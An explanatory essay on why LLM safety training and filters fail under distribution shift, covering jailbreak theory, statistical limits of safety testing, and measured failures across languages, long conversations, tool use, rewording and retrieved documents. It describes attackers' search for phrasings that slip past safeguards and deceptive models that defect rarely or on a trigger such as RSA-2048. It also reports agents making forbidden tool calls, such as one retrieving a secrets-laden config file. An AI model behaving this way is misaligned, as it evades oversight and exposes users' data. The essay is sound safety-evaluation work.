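Logs from existing products don't include the new kinds of requests people will make of future ones. When a chatbot gains access to email or the ability to run code, people start asking for things that would have been pointless before. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results across the GPT-5 releases don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

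### Two explanations from 2023

Gaps in the data explain some failures of safety training, but models also give harmful answers to requests that their developers specifically prepared for. In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons.

The paper "Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls one cause of jailbreaks competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt where refusing would conflict with following instructions or continuing the text plausibly. If the model's training on those goals outweighs its safety training, the model complies.

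The other was mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the best models available. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of their prompts, including all 32 based on the companies' own red teaming. Those 32 matter most because earlier safety work had been designed to handle such requests. It had covered the subject of each request, but not every way someone might present it.

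They also argued that making models larger wouldn't solve either problem. A bigger model trained on the same goals would still have the conflict between them, and it might learn new abilities faster than its safety training expanded to cover them. They concluded that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This applies to filters too, since a simple filter may fail to understand a request that the model understands.

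The success rates are out of date, but researchers still use the two explanations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and tries to refine them by examining which kinds of language each training stage covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new experimental support for mismatched generalisation. OpenAI's progress between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra shows that better training can greatly reduce the problem. This is compatible with the 2023 argument, which was only that scale alone wouldn't be enough.

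Newer training methods partly address both causes. A model that has learned to reason about a policy can, in principle, apply it to a request unlike any in its training data. Yuan and colleagues' reward reduces the conflict between goals, because a seriously unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. The reward can't remove the conflict entirely, since the model still has everything it learned in pretraining.

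Other recent experiments suggest that the 2023 account is incomplete. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested a Mistral model before any fine-tuning. It identified 84% of the unsafe prompts in a test when they asked it to classify them, but it often answered such prompts anyway. Pathmanathan and Huang found something similar in small models that had been through deliberative alignment. When a model gave an unsafe answer, they sampled eight answers to the same prompt, and in many cases more than half were safe. The unsafe ones resembled what the model would have produced before its safety training. Choosing the answer that least resembled such output reduced successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the test.

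More user data would help most with mismatched generalisation, because developers would see the unusual forms that real requests take. It would help less with competing objectives, which depend on what the training rewards, or with old behaviour that survives the training. Even a developer that refreshes its data continually has to notice each new attack, label it, retrain the model and test the result before releasing an update. A delay of some weeks is tolerable for spam about miracle cures, but in that time anyone who knows about a jailbreak for weapons questions can keep using it unless something outside the model stops them.

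## What the i.i.d. assumption guarantees

Before a release, a developer tests a model on a sample of requests to estimate how often it will fail on the rest. Under the i.i.d. assumption, probability theory gives this estimate a margin of error. The margin is small enough to be useful for common failures, but for rare ones it is too wide to rule out a lot of harm, even if the model passes every test.

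### What a clean test proves

The basic result is an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Let *p* be the true failure rate, the share of all requests in the distribution to which the model gives a harmful response. A developer tests *n* requests and measures a failure rate of *p̂*. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the true rate is higher than the measured one by a margin of *t* or more:

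Pr(*p* − *p̂* ≥ *t*) ≤ exp(−2*nt*²)

If the developer accepts a 5% chance of being wrong, the margin is about 1.22 divided by the square root of *n*. For 10,000 tests the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so a model that failed 2% of them has a true failure rate below 3.2%, with 95% confidence. The inequality holds for any distribution and any model, even if nobody understands how the model works. It requires only that the tests are independent draws from the distribution and that the developer hasn't used them to train the model or to choose between versions of it.

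When the model passes every test, a more direct calculation gives a much tighter limit on its failure rate. A model with a true failure rate of *p* passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, the model would pass every test less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call the 3/*n* limit the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 paper on medical statistics.

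Showing that a system meets a modest target takes few tests. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on systems trained by reinforcement learning, calculates that about 45 clean runs are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a system fails less than 5% of the time. A popular chatbot needs a far lower failure rate. Suppose it handles 100 million conversations a day and has passed 10,000 tests without a failure. The rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.03%, which is still compatible with up to 30,000 harmful responses a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise multiplies the failure rate found in testing by the number of requests to estimate expected incidents.

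The figure of 30,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard exact method gives a lower limit of zero whenever testing finds no harmful responses. More testing would narrow the range only slowly. To show that the chatbot fails at most once a day, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of the product's traffic.

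Kaur applied this reasoning to eight public test sets, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A model that gives a harmful response once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. If the rate is one in 100,000, a developer needs almost 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Kaur's argument still leaves the tests some value. If a developer wants to know whether a model fails 1% of the time or 0.5%, a perfect score on 520 prompts makes the worse rate about 14 times less likely relative to the better one, which is strong evidence. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same score lowers the odds of the worse rate by less than a quarter. Tests of this size can therefore show that a model rarely insults people, but they are too small to show that it almost never helps someone make a nerve agent.

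### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

An ordinary test records only whether each response was harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each request by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful response on any one attempt. If a model refuses a request 999 times out of 1,000, a test that tries the request once will probably record a pass, even though the elicitation probability is 0.001.

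The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, found that each tenfold increase in the number of requests moves the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability towards zero by roughly the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no harmful response. But under this forecast, users who send 100,000 such requests will probably find one that elicits a harmful response about a tenth of the time.

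To test the method, the researchers had a language model generate up to 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities in a small sample and extended the line to a larger sample. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across their main tests of the most dangerous single request, the forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from average behaviour. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they reassure the developer.

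The overall risk can be high even when each request is unlikely to succeed. If each of 100,000 independent requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a recipe, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

A developer can use a forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten to decide where to look, but it's weak evidence that a model is safe. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, since counting every possible wording of it would have taken far more computation. A smaller experiment counted any response containing a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases there, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the most dangerous request would succeed more than half the time. The largest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in requests, so a developer with billions of requests would have to extrapolate well beyond the range anyone has checked.

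Newer methods try to estimate the rates of rarer failures with less computing power. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, samples harmful responses from it, and calculates how likely the original model would be to write them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations loses precision when failures are rare enough. Its alternative searches for prompts that make a model use extreme amounts of computing power, then estimates how often such prompts would appear in a reference set.

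These estimates still depend on the requests the researchers chose. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. They hope that past requests will often represent future ones, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may use a model in new settings.

### When inputs aren't independent

Requests to a chatbot aren't independent. Each message in a conversation depends on the earlier ones, and a model that has complied with one harmful request may keep complying for the rest of the conversation. Ten thousand messages from 1,000 conversations therefore provide less information than 10,000 messages each sent by a different person.

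Statisticians correct for this with a quantity called the design effect, which Kaur applies to safety tests. If each cluster contains *m* items and the correlation between items in a cluster is *ρ*, the design effect is:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent tests that would be equally informative. With ten messages per conversation and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 10,000 messages are about as informative as 5,300 independent ones. The limit after a clean test rises from 0.03% of messages to nearly 0.06%. Kaur describes the correction as an approximation, but a more careful model also raises the limit.

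Test sets have clusters too, since their writers often produce many prompts from one template. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a model from 2023, shows how clustering can obscure a result. The company tried 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each. It flagged four prompts but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. For one of the four, about half the responses went wrong. Kaur argues that readers can calculate the share of prompts that were flagged but not the share of responses that were harmful, even though a response is what a user receives.

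Repetition by a successful attacker is harder to correct for. Someone who finds a request that works has good reason to send it again or post it for others to copy. Suppose that a chatbot fails in one of every 10,000 conversations on average, but its failures always come in runs of 100 because one person keeps repeating what worked. A developer who examines 10,000 consecutive conversations will find no failures about 99% of the time. If the failures were independent, the same check would find none only 37% of the time. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but when they come in runs, the developer will usually conclude that the model never fails.

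### When the mix of inputs changes

The other half of the assumption, that inputs are identically distributed, fails when new users or new features change the mix of requests. Even a small change can have a large effect on the failure rate. Suppose that a model fails on 0.01% of ordinary requests and on 50% of unusual ones, perhaps because the unusual ones take a form that its safety training didn't cover. Unusual requests make up 0.1% of traffic, and the developer's tests contain none of them. The overall failure rate is:

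(0.999 × 0.01%) + (0.001 × 50%) ≈ 0.06%

This is six times the rate the tests measured. With 100 million conversations a day, the developer expects 10,000 failures and gets 60,000, of which 50,000 come from the unusual requests. If the unusual share grows to 1%, the overall rate rises to 0.51%, about 51 times the tested rate, even though the model hasn't changed.

This example also shows the value of recent user data. A random sample of 10,000 requests from current traffic would include about ten unusual ones, and the model would fail on about five. The developer would notice the failures and could start collecting more of the unusual requests. A test set from last year would not reveal the problem, and neither would the random sample if the unusual requests were one in a million instead of one in a thousand.

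Public test sets don't represent ordinary traffic well. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions, both on a measure of shared vocabulary and on one of shared meaning. This difference is partly deliberate, because the test sets imitate attackers. How well they do so is unknown, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

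Without some assumption about how test inputs relate to real ones, a test with no failures sets no limit on how often the model will fail in use. The model might fail on every request of a certain kind, and the test might contain almost none of that kind while real users send little else. This case is extreme, but no number of additional tests from the same source would rule it out.

An attacker's prompts are neither independent nor identically distributed. If one phrasing in a million gets past the safety training, ordinary users will seldom find it, but an attacker may find it after a few hundred attempts and can then use it every time. The average failure rate in last month's traffic is a poor predictor of how long that search will take.

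Developers can measure this by hiring people to conduct such a search, but Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 requests, each of which depends on the previous response, has run only one trial. Counting them as 100 trials would make the test seem far more conclusive than it was. One good trial can still be very informative. For instance, in one of Kaur's examples, a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, so a single failed campaign is as strong evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean prompts. But few developers know how often their testers would succeed against an unsafe model, because developers rarely report having testers attack one.

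### A bound for two different distributions

Some mathematical results allow the test distribution and the deployment distribution to differ. The best known comes from work on domain adaptation, the problem of using a classifier on data unlike its training data. The computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 that:

*e*(T) ≤ *e*(S) + ½*d*(S, T) + *λ*

S is the source distribution, from which the developer took the training and test data, and T is the target distribution, which the classifier meets in use. *e*(S) and *e*(T) are the classifier's error rates on S and T. *d*(S, T) measures how far apart the two distributions are. Two classifiers of the same type, such as two copies of a neural network with different weights, may disagree more often on one distribution than on the other, and *d*(S, T) is twice the largest difference in disagreement rate that any such pair can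 produce. The last term, *λ*, is the lowest sum of error rates on S and T that any single classifier of this type could achieve. It is large if no classifier of this type can do well on both distributions.

We can apply the bound to the mixture example by treating the model as a classifier that makes an error whenever it responds harmfully. The two distributions differ in 0.1% of requests, so ½*d*(S, T) is at most 0.1%. If *λ* is negligible, the error rate in use is at most 0.01% + 0.1%, or 0.11%. The true figure was 0.06%, so the bound is correct and fairly tight. But calculating it requires knowing that unusual requests make up 0.1% of traffic, which a real developer wouldn't know in advance.

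For a deployed language model, the bound rarely yields a usable number. Estimating *d*(S, T) requires a sample of the requests that people will send after release, and estimating *λ* requires labels for them too. Modern neural networks are also flexible enough to tell almost any two kinds of text apart. If a new product brings requests that are easy to distinguish from the old ones, ½*d*(S, T) is close to 1, and the bound only limits the error rate to about 100%. Even a difference of 1% would be 100 times as large as a failure rate of 0.01%. Attackers also choose their requests after seeing how the classifier behaves, so T depends on the classifier that the developer releases.

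The bound is most useful as a list of conditions. Low test error guarantees low error in deployment only if the requests in deployment stay similar to those in testing and a single classifier can handle both.

### Hubinger and Christiano on matching the data

One solution to the problems caused by differences between distributions is to remove those differences by taking the training data from the requests that the model will face. Two alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, discussed how much this could achieve. Their exchange on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, began with Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020).

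Christiano considered a model that learns from old questions, such as forecasts from the past few years, and then has to answer new ones about the future. Developers normally hope that what the model learned from the old questions carries over. Christiano proposed that people learn from the old questions instead. As Rohin Shah explained in the Alignment Newsletter, they would write a description of how the world works that fitted the old data, and use it to answer a random sample of the new questions. A model would then train on their answers and answer the remaining new questions. Because the sample was random, the training questions and the ones the model answered afterwards would come from the same distribution, and Christiano wrote in the comments that "neural nets are fine in that regime".

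The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied with a counterexample. Suppose a model trains on *N* answers and then gives 10*N* more. If it gives a catastrophic answer at random once in every 10*N* questions, it has about a 90% chance of getting through training without one and about a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in use. This is true even if both sets of questions come from the same distribution. Christiano agreed, writing that "you still only get a bound on average quality", and that preventing failures too rare to appear in training would take something more. He also accepted that in the real world the distribution will change between training and use. He meant his proposal to leave only this problem of robustness, which he hoped other methods could solve.

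Hubinger sided with Kokotajlo. He thought training on i.i.d. samples from deployment helps a lot, because with unlimited data the model would end up behaving correctly. With limited data, a developer could still get a deceptive model that "defects some percentage of the time".

In a longer response to the proposal, Hubinger doubted that deployment data can ever be truly i.i.d. Developers use one set of inputs for training and another for real work, and a deceptive model might respond to that difference even if the questions look the same, for example by working out how much time has passed. Christiano had earlier described a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. Until someone found the factors, no test could include them, so no test would reveal the problem.

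Hubinger thought the real advantage of Christiano's approach was that people could check the model's answers. If they check a random sample during deployment, any bad answer might be caught. Another researcher objected that this amounted to the i.i.d. assumption, because random selection is what makes the checked answers representative of the unchecked ones. The two ended up fairly close, agreeing that a match between training data and validation data (examples the developer keeps back for testing) mainly affects the model's performance, while a match between validation data and deployment data is what matters for safety.

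A chatbot developer can therefore train on any data, including synthetic prompts, paid attacks and old logs, and still obtain a valid limit on the average failure rate by checking a random sample of live conversations. The limit applies only to the period sampled and the conversations the developer may read, which excludes many business customers and everyone who has opted out. Kokotajlo's objection still applies in full because the limit is on the average.

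Developers can test whether old traffic matches new traffic closely enough, as Williams and colleagues did by replaying old conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the team fixed its predictions for GPT-5.4 before it could see any data from real use. A run of accurate predictions made this way would be good evidence that ordinary use changes slowly.

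### Cheap errors and catastrophic ones

Christiano argues in *Low stakes alignment* that a developer can tolerate a changing distribution if it can retrain the model before the errors add up to serious harm. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the model does badly until the developer retrains it on the new inputs, so nobody has to predict the change.

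Christiano also gives a formal version. Let *T* be the number of decisions that the system makes, *ρ* the most that any one decision can cost, and *k* the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from what has happened. The aim is for the total loss, compared with a system that always behaves as it should, to grow no faster than:

*ρ* × *k* × √*T*

When the number of decisions grows 100-fold, the limit on the total loss grows only tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for simple learning problems, in which the error surface has a single valley. Neural networks don't meet that condition, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly and says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this.

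Spam for fake medicines fits the low-stakes case well. If a new scam leads a chatbot to write 1,000 misleading advertisements a day, and retraining takes two weeks, the chatbot will write 14,000 of them before it learns to refuse. Each advertisement does little harm, and the developer can reduce the total by retraining faster.

Now suppose the new requests are for a working method for making a nerve agent. The formula is the same, but *ρ* is enormous, and a limit that allows even one mistake is useless. Even if the developer adds the successful request to the training data the same afternoon, the user will still have the method. Christiano therefore divides alignment into low-stakes problems and the handling of catastrophes, and says the second part is harder even to define.

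A filter that developers can update in days instead of weeks reduces *k*, which makes it valuable against spam and other frequent, minor misuse, but it doesn't reduce the harm from a recipe that has already reached someone.

Retraining also requires someone to recognise the errors. Christiano warns that the world could deteriorate through thousands of small decisions that people don't understand, even if no single decision is dangerous. Users may never complain about a chatbot that gives slightly bad medical advice in a confident tone, so its developers may never learn that they need to retrain it.

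### The same limits apply to a filter

Filters that learn from examples rely on the i.i.d. assumption too. If a filter catches all of 300 harmful requests in a test, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 1%, but only for requests like those 300. Developers may have far fewer realistic examples of severe misuse than of ordinary chat, so the limit on missed attacks is often looser than the limit on false positives. The limit on false positives can be loose as well, since a filter that wrongly blocks none of 10,000 harmless conversations in a test could still block up to 30,000 a day on a service that handles 100 million harmless conversations daily.

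A new product can cause a filter to miss more harmful text and flag more harmless text. Suppose a developer sets the threshold using short questions, and the chatbot then begins to read long documents. Harmful passages may score lower when surrounded by pages of harmless text, and harmless documents on toxicology may score higher than any question in the test.

Some filters depend on the i.i.d. assumption less than others. Recognising that a question is about biology is easier than recognising that it's dangerous. A filter that blocks nearly all biology questions, as Claude Fable 5's did at launch, should therefore cope better with new kinds of dangerous question, but it also blocks more harmless ones.

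Because the model and the filter may fail on the same requests, a developer can't multiply the upper limits on their failure rates to get a limit for the two combined. Separate tests that put each failure rate below 1% don't show that fewer than one harmful request in 10,000 gets past both. To support that claim, the developer would have to test the two together on about 30,000 harmful requests and have none get through.

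## Measured failures when inputs change

Ordinary use can take a model beyond what its safety training covered. Users might write in Swahili, talk to a chatbot for hours or connect it to their company's database. Inputs to filters change too, such as when people reword a message or a product starts adding documents to each request. Researchers usually test models and filters on different prompts, so we can't rank the two by failure rate, but we can see which changes cause failures in each.

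### Other languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out that developers do most of their safety work in English. People who use a chatbot in another language may get less protection. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages (those with little text to train on) as in high-resource ones. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), this happened even when users weren't trying to get round the safeguards.

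More recent models still show a gap between English and other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in the other languages, or 9.3% of 375. The rates ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. The true gap could be fairly small, because by the rule of three, zero failures in 75 requests is compatible with a failure rate of up to 4% in English. A small guard model labelled the answers, and it may make more mistakes outside English. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) also reports that every model had its lowest rate of harmful answers in English, but the differences within individual models were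 too small to distinguish from chance.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety* offers a partial explanation. Its experiments measured a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals. In most combinations of model and language, harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili produced this pattern at less than 10% of its strength in English. The models seemed to represent what the prompts meant without connecting it to refusal, as Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation would predict.

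### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI said parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows.

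*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports a similar pattern in nine chatbots. Mental health risk usually built up over many messages rather than appearing in one terrible answer, so a test of only the first response would miss it. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) confirms that a conversation that starts safely can become unsafe later.

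*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the user's behavior during a conversation. A language model played a teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, based on 106 scenarios written by clinicians. When a chatbot refused a request or set a limit, the software copied the conversation. The teenager then accepted the chatbot's response in one copy and pushed back in another.

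Pushing back raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 for mental health diagnoses and 9.7 for advice on medication. Telling the model that the user was a teenager reduced the increase for substance misuse to 4.0 points, but the increase for diagnoses was still 9.9. It also cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but the rate of failure to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%.

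Where the chatbots' reasoning was visible, noticing a risk helped little by itself. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it mentioned the risk but didn't plan every step the clinicians' criteria required, and 14% when it planned every step. When the reasoning deliberately left out a step, it was almost always because the teenager had already refused it. This looks more like a conflict between goals than a gap in what the model had learned to recognise.

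No real teenagers took part. Another language model judged the replies, and it agreed only moderately with clinicians on replies where a criterion applied. The overall rates overstate how often a single conversation goes wrong, because they count a chatbot as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario. The comparison between copies is stronger evidence because the same judge scored both.

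### Models that use tools

An agent that has learned to refuse harmful requests in chat can still carry out similar ones by calling a tool, for example to transfer money or open a patient's records. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) sent matching requests to five open-weight models with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The requests sent with tools also named the tools to use, so the change in wording may explain part of the difference.

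Command R 7B had the lowest rate mainly because it rarely called tools. It called one for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of early 2026, mostly with jailbreaks but also with legitimate requests. In 3.8% of the runs with legitimate requests, the model made a tool call that the rules forbade. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for almost two thirds of these cases. In one, a user asked it to check a single setting and it retrieved the whole configuration file, which contained secrets. When the business's instructions encouraged the model to use tools freely, the rate across all six models rose from 1.8% to 7.7%. A business's instructions alone can therefore change how safely a model behaves.

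The internal signal for refusal also weakened in this setting in four of the five models Gupta and colleagues tested. Restoring the signal prevented only some of the unsafe tool calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports how well such a signal separates harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deriving the signal from agent requests instead of chat raised its score on agent requests from 0.740 to 0.834.

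### Filters and rewording

A filter should give the same verdict on two sentences with the same meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested this on six open-weight guard models, which are filters built from language models. A language model reworded each response several times and discarded versions whose meaning had changed. The researchers then counted how often at least one rewording changed the filter's verdict.

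At least one of several rewordings changed a filter's verdict for less than 1% of the texts it had confidently rated safe, but for between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe. A developer who tested only harmless text would conclude that the filters were extremely stable. A single rewording is less likely to change the verdict than these figures suggest, because each text was reworded several times.

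The researchers then trained the filters to give similar scores to every version of a response. Using the average score as the target pushed the filters towards labelling everything safe, so the researchers used a more cautious target. With that target, verdicts changed between 45% and 81% less often, and accuracy on a separate safety test rose for five of the six filters.

The improvement carried over only partly to styles that weren't in the training, such as legal language and pirate talk. For the larger Llama Guard model, the share of confidently unsafe responses whose verdict changed fell from 58% to 37%. But the share of confidently safe responses whose verdict changed rose from 6% to 10% for that model and from 19% to 27% for the larger Granite Guardian model, so more harmless text in unusual styles would trigger a block.

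Filters also have trouble with languages other than English. Recent guard models cover as many as 119 languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that much of their training data is machine-translated from English and independent tests still find weaknesses. *HaloGuard 1.0* adds that prompts written by language models tend to be tidy and uniform, which inflates a filter's accuracy in testing. Its developers spread 46 languages across harmful and harmless examples so that the filter wouldn't treat a language as a sign of danger.

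### Retrieved documents

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the user's question before the model answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) examined whether harmless documents affect filters. The researchers tested five language models acting as filters on 6,795 harmful queries, first with each query alone and then with five passages from Wikipedia added.

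Input filters changed their verdicts in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Output filters changed their verdicts on 8.4% of responses. In a sample of 150 of those changes checked by hand, 64% were for the worse.

Input verdicts changed for about 14% of 1,569 safe queries that resemble harmful ones, but two thirds of those changes corrected a false positive. The documents apparently made everything look safer, an effect similar to raising the threshold.

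A single document was enough to cause most of the changes, and random documents often had nearly as much effect as relevant ones. Telling the filters to ignore the documents reduced the number of changes in several cases, but for four of the five input filters it increased the proportion of changes that were for the worse. Having one filter reason for longer reduced the rate of changes by only 0.5 percentage points for inputs and 1.5 for outputs.

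A developer could avoid much of the problem by running the input filter only on the user's question. The filter would then miss anything harmful in the documents, so the developer would need to check those separately.

### A larger change of format

The steepest fall comes from a 2026 competition at PAN, a series of shared tasks in text analysis. Teams had to decide whether an AI model's written reasoning was safe or unsafe, and the organisers scored them by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags:

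F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a classifier flags 100 texts, of which 80 are unsafe, and misses another 120 unsafe ones. Its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.4, so its F1 is 0.53. This is below the ordinary average of precision and recall, 0.6, because F1 penalises a large gap between them. The competition used macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe texts.

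*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports that a classifier based on the language model XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.834 on validation data from the same source as its training data, but 0.448 on the PAN competition's test. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if half the texts were unsafe.

The training examples were in one language and averaged 40 to 56 reasoning steps, while the test examples were in more than 15 languages and averaged five steps. Validation scores couldn't reveal the problem and favored the wrong classifier, since a simpler one that counted words scored lower in validation (0.793) but higher in the test (0.500).

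Condrey did better by replacing the trained classifier with two simpler checks. A general-purpose language model judged whether the user's query was harmful, and a list of over 100 phrase patterns in 22 languages detected refusals. The system labeled a text unsafe if the query was harmful and there was no refusal. This scored 0.640, and combining it with other signals raised the score to 0.660. The winning team scored 0.75, which was still below the trained classifier's validation score.

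A change this large is unusual for an established chatbot, but it could easily happen when a company uses a chat filter to check an agent's reasoning.

### Detecting a shift while it happens

A filter doesn't produce an error message when its accuracy falls. Developers need labels to measure accuracy, and people may not label new traffic for days or weeks. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a method that detects a change using only the classifier's own scores.

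The program first stores 100 or 200 scores from normal traffic as a reference. It then keeps a sliding window of the same number of recent scores, and compares the two sets after each new prompt with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of scores at or below *x*. The test finds the largest gap between the two sets:

*D* = max |*F*recent(*x*) − *F*reference(*x*)|

If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 55% of the recent ones are, *D* is at least 0.35. To set the alarm level, Leong ran the program on 50 streams of normal prompts and chose a value that the largest gap rarely exceeded.

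Leong then ran 800 trials with four classifiers and five kinds of change, including rewording and a mix of languages. Each trial used a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from the changed source. The alarm went off in every trial, but Leong counted only 694 as successes, because in the other 106 it went off before the change or during a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100, successful alarms came an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

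This was an easy test because the new prompts were mostly harmful and completely replaced the old ones. Even a perfect filter would set off the alarm, since its scores should rise when harmful prompts arrive. The alarm shows that the scores have changed, not that the filter has become less accurate. A filter that mistakes new harmful prompts for ordinary ones may give them ordinary scores, which would not set off the alarm.

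Small changes are also hard to detect. In a simulation where the new prompts made up a constant share of traffic, the test detected them at least 80% of the time only when their share reached 20%. Unusual requests that make up 0.1% of traffic can multiply a model's failure rate, but the test would almost certainly miss them. A method that adds up small deviations over time detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts, but it gave contradictory results on more varied traffic.

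The main method's false alarm rate also rose, from 4.3% to 23.4%, when Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including creative writing and code. Resetting the alarm level on a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%. The alarm, like the filter, therefore needs recent, realistic traffic.

### Recalibrating after the alarm

The next stage, weighted conformal prediction, is meant to make the filter reliable again without new labels. Ordinary conformal prediction produces a set of plausible labels instead of a single verdict. For each labelled example, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. It then finds a cutoff that about 90% of these values fall below. For a new prompt, the set includes every label whose value, calculated the same way, is within the cutoff. The filter can act if the set contains only "harmful" or only "harmless",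 and otherwise it abstains.

If the new prompts come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. This share is called coverage. To maintain it after a change, the weighted version gives each old example a weight:

*w*(*x*) = *p*new(*x*) / *p*old(*x*)

When the program recalculates the cutoff, it gives more weight to examples that resemble the new traffic. The probabilities of a prompt appearing in the old and new traffic are unknown, so Leong estimated their ratio by training a simple model to distinguish old prompts from new ones using the classifier's internal representations.

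This step failed for three of the four classifiers. Their representations were so detailed that the simple model could separate old examples from new ones perfectly. Every old example looked completely unlike the new traffic and received the same minimum weight, so the weighting had almost no effect. After rewording, Llama Guard's coverage fell from 89% to 17.5%, and weighting recovered only 1.5 percentage points. The method worked much better for the fourth classifier, DeBERTa, whose coverage fell from 91% to 39.5% and recovered to 78.5%.

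Compressing the representations to 32 numbers improved Llama Guard's coverage from 55.5% to 88.5%, and that of ShieldGemma, another guard model, from 69% to 89.5%. Leong tested only one kind of change, a switch to public jailbreak prompts. The labelled examples were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, a bigger change than reweighting can properly correct.

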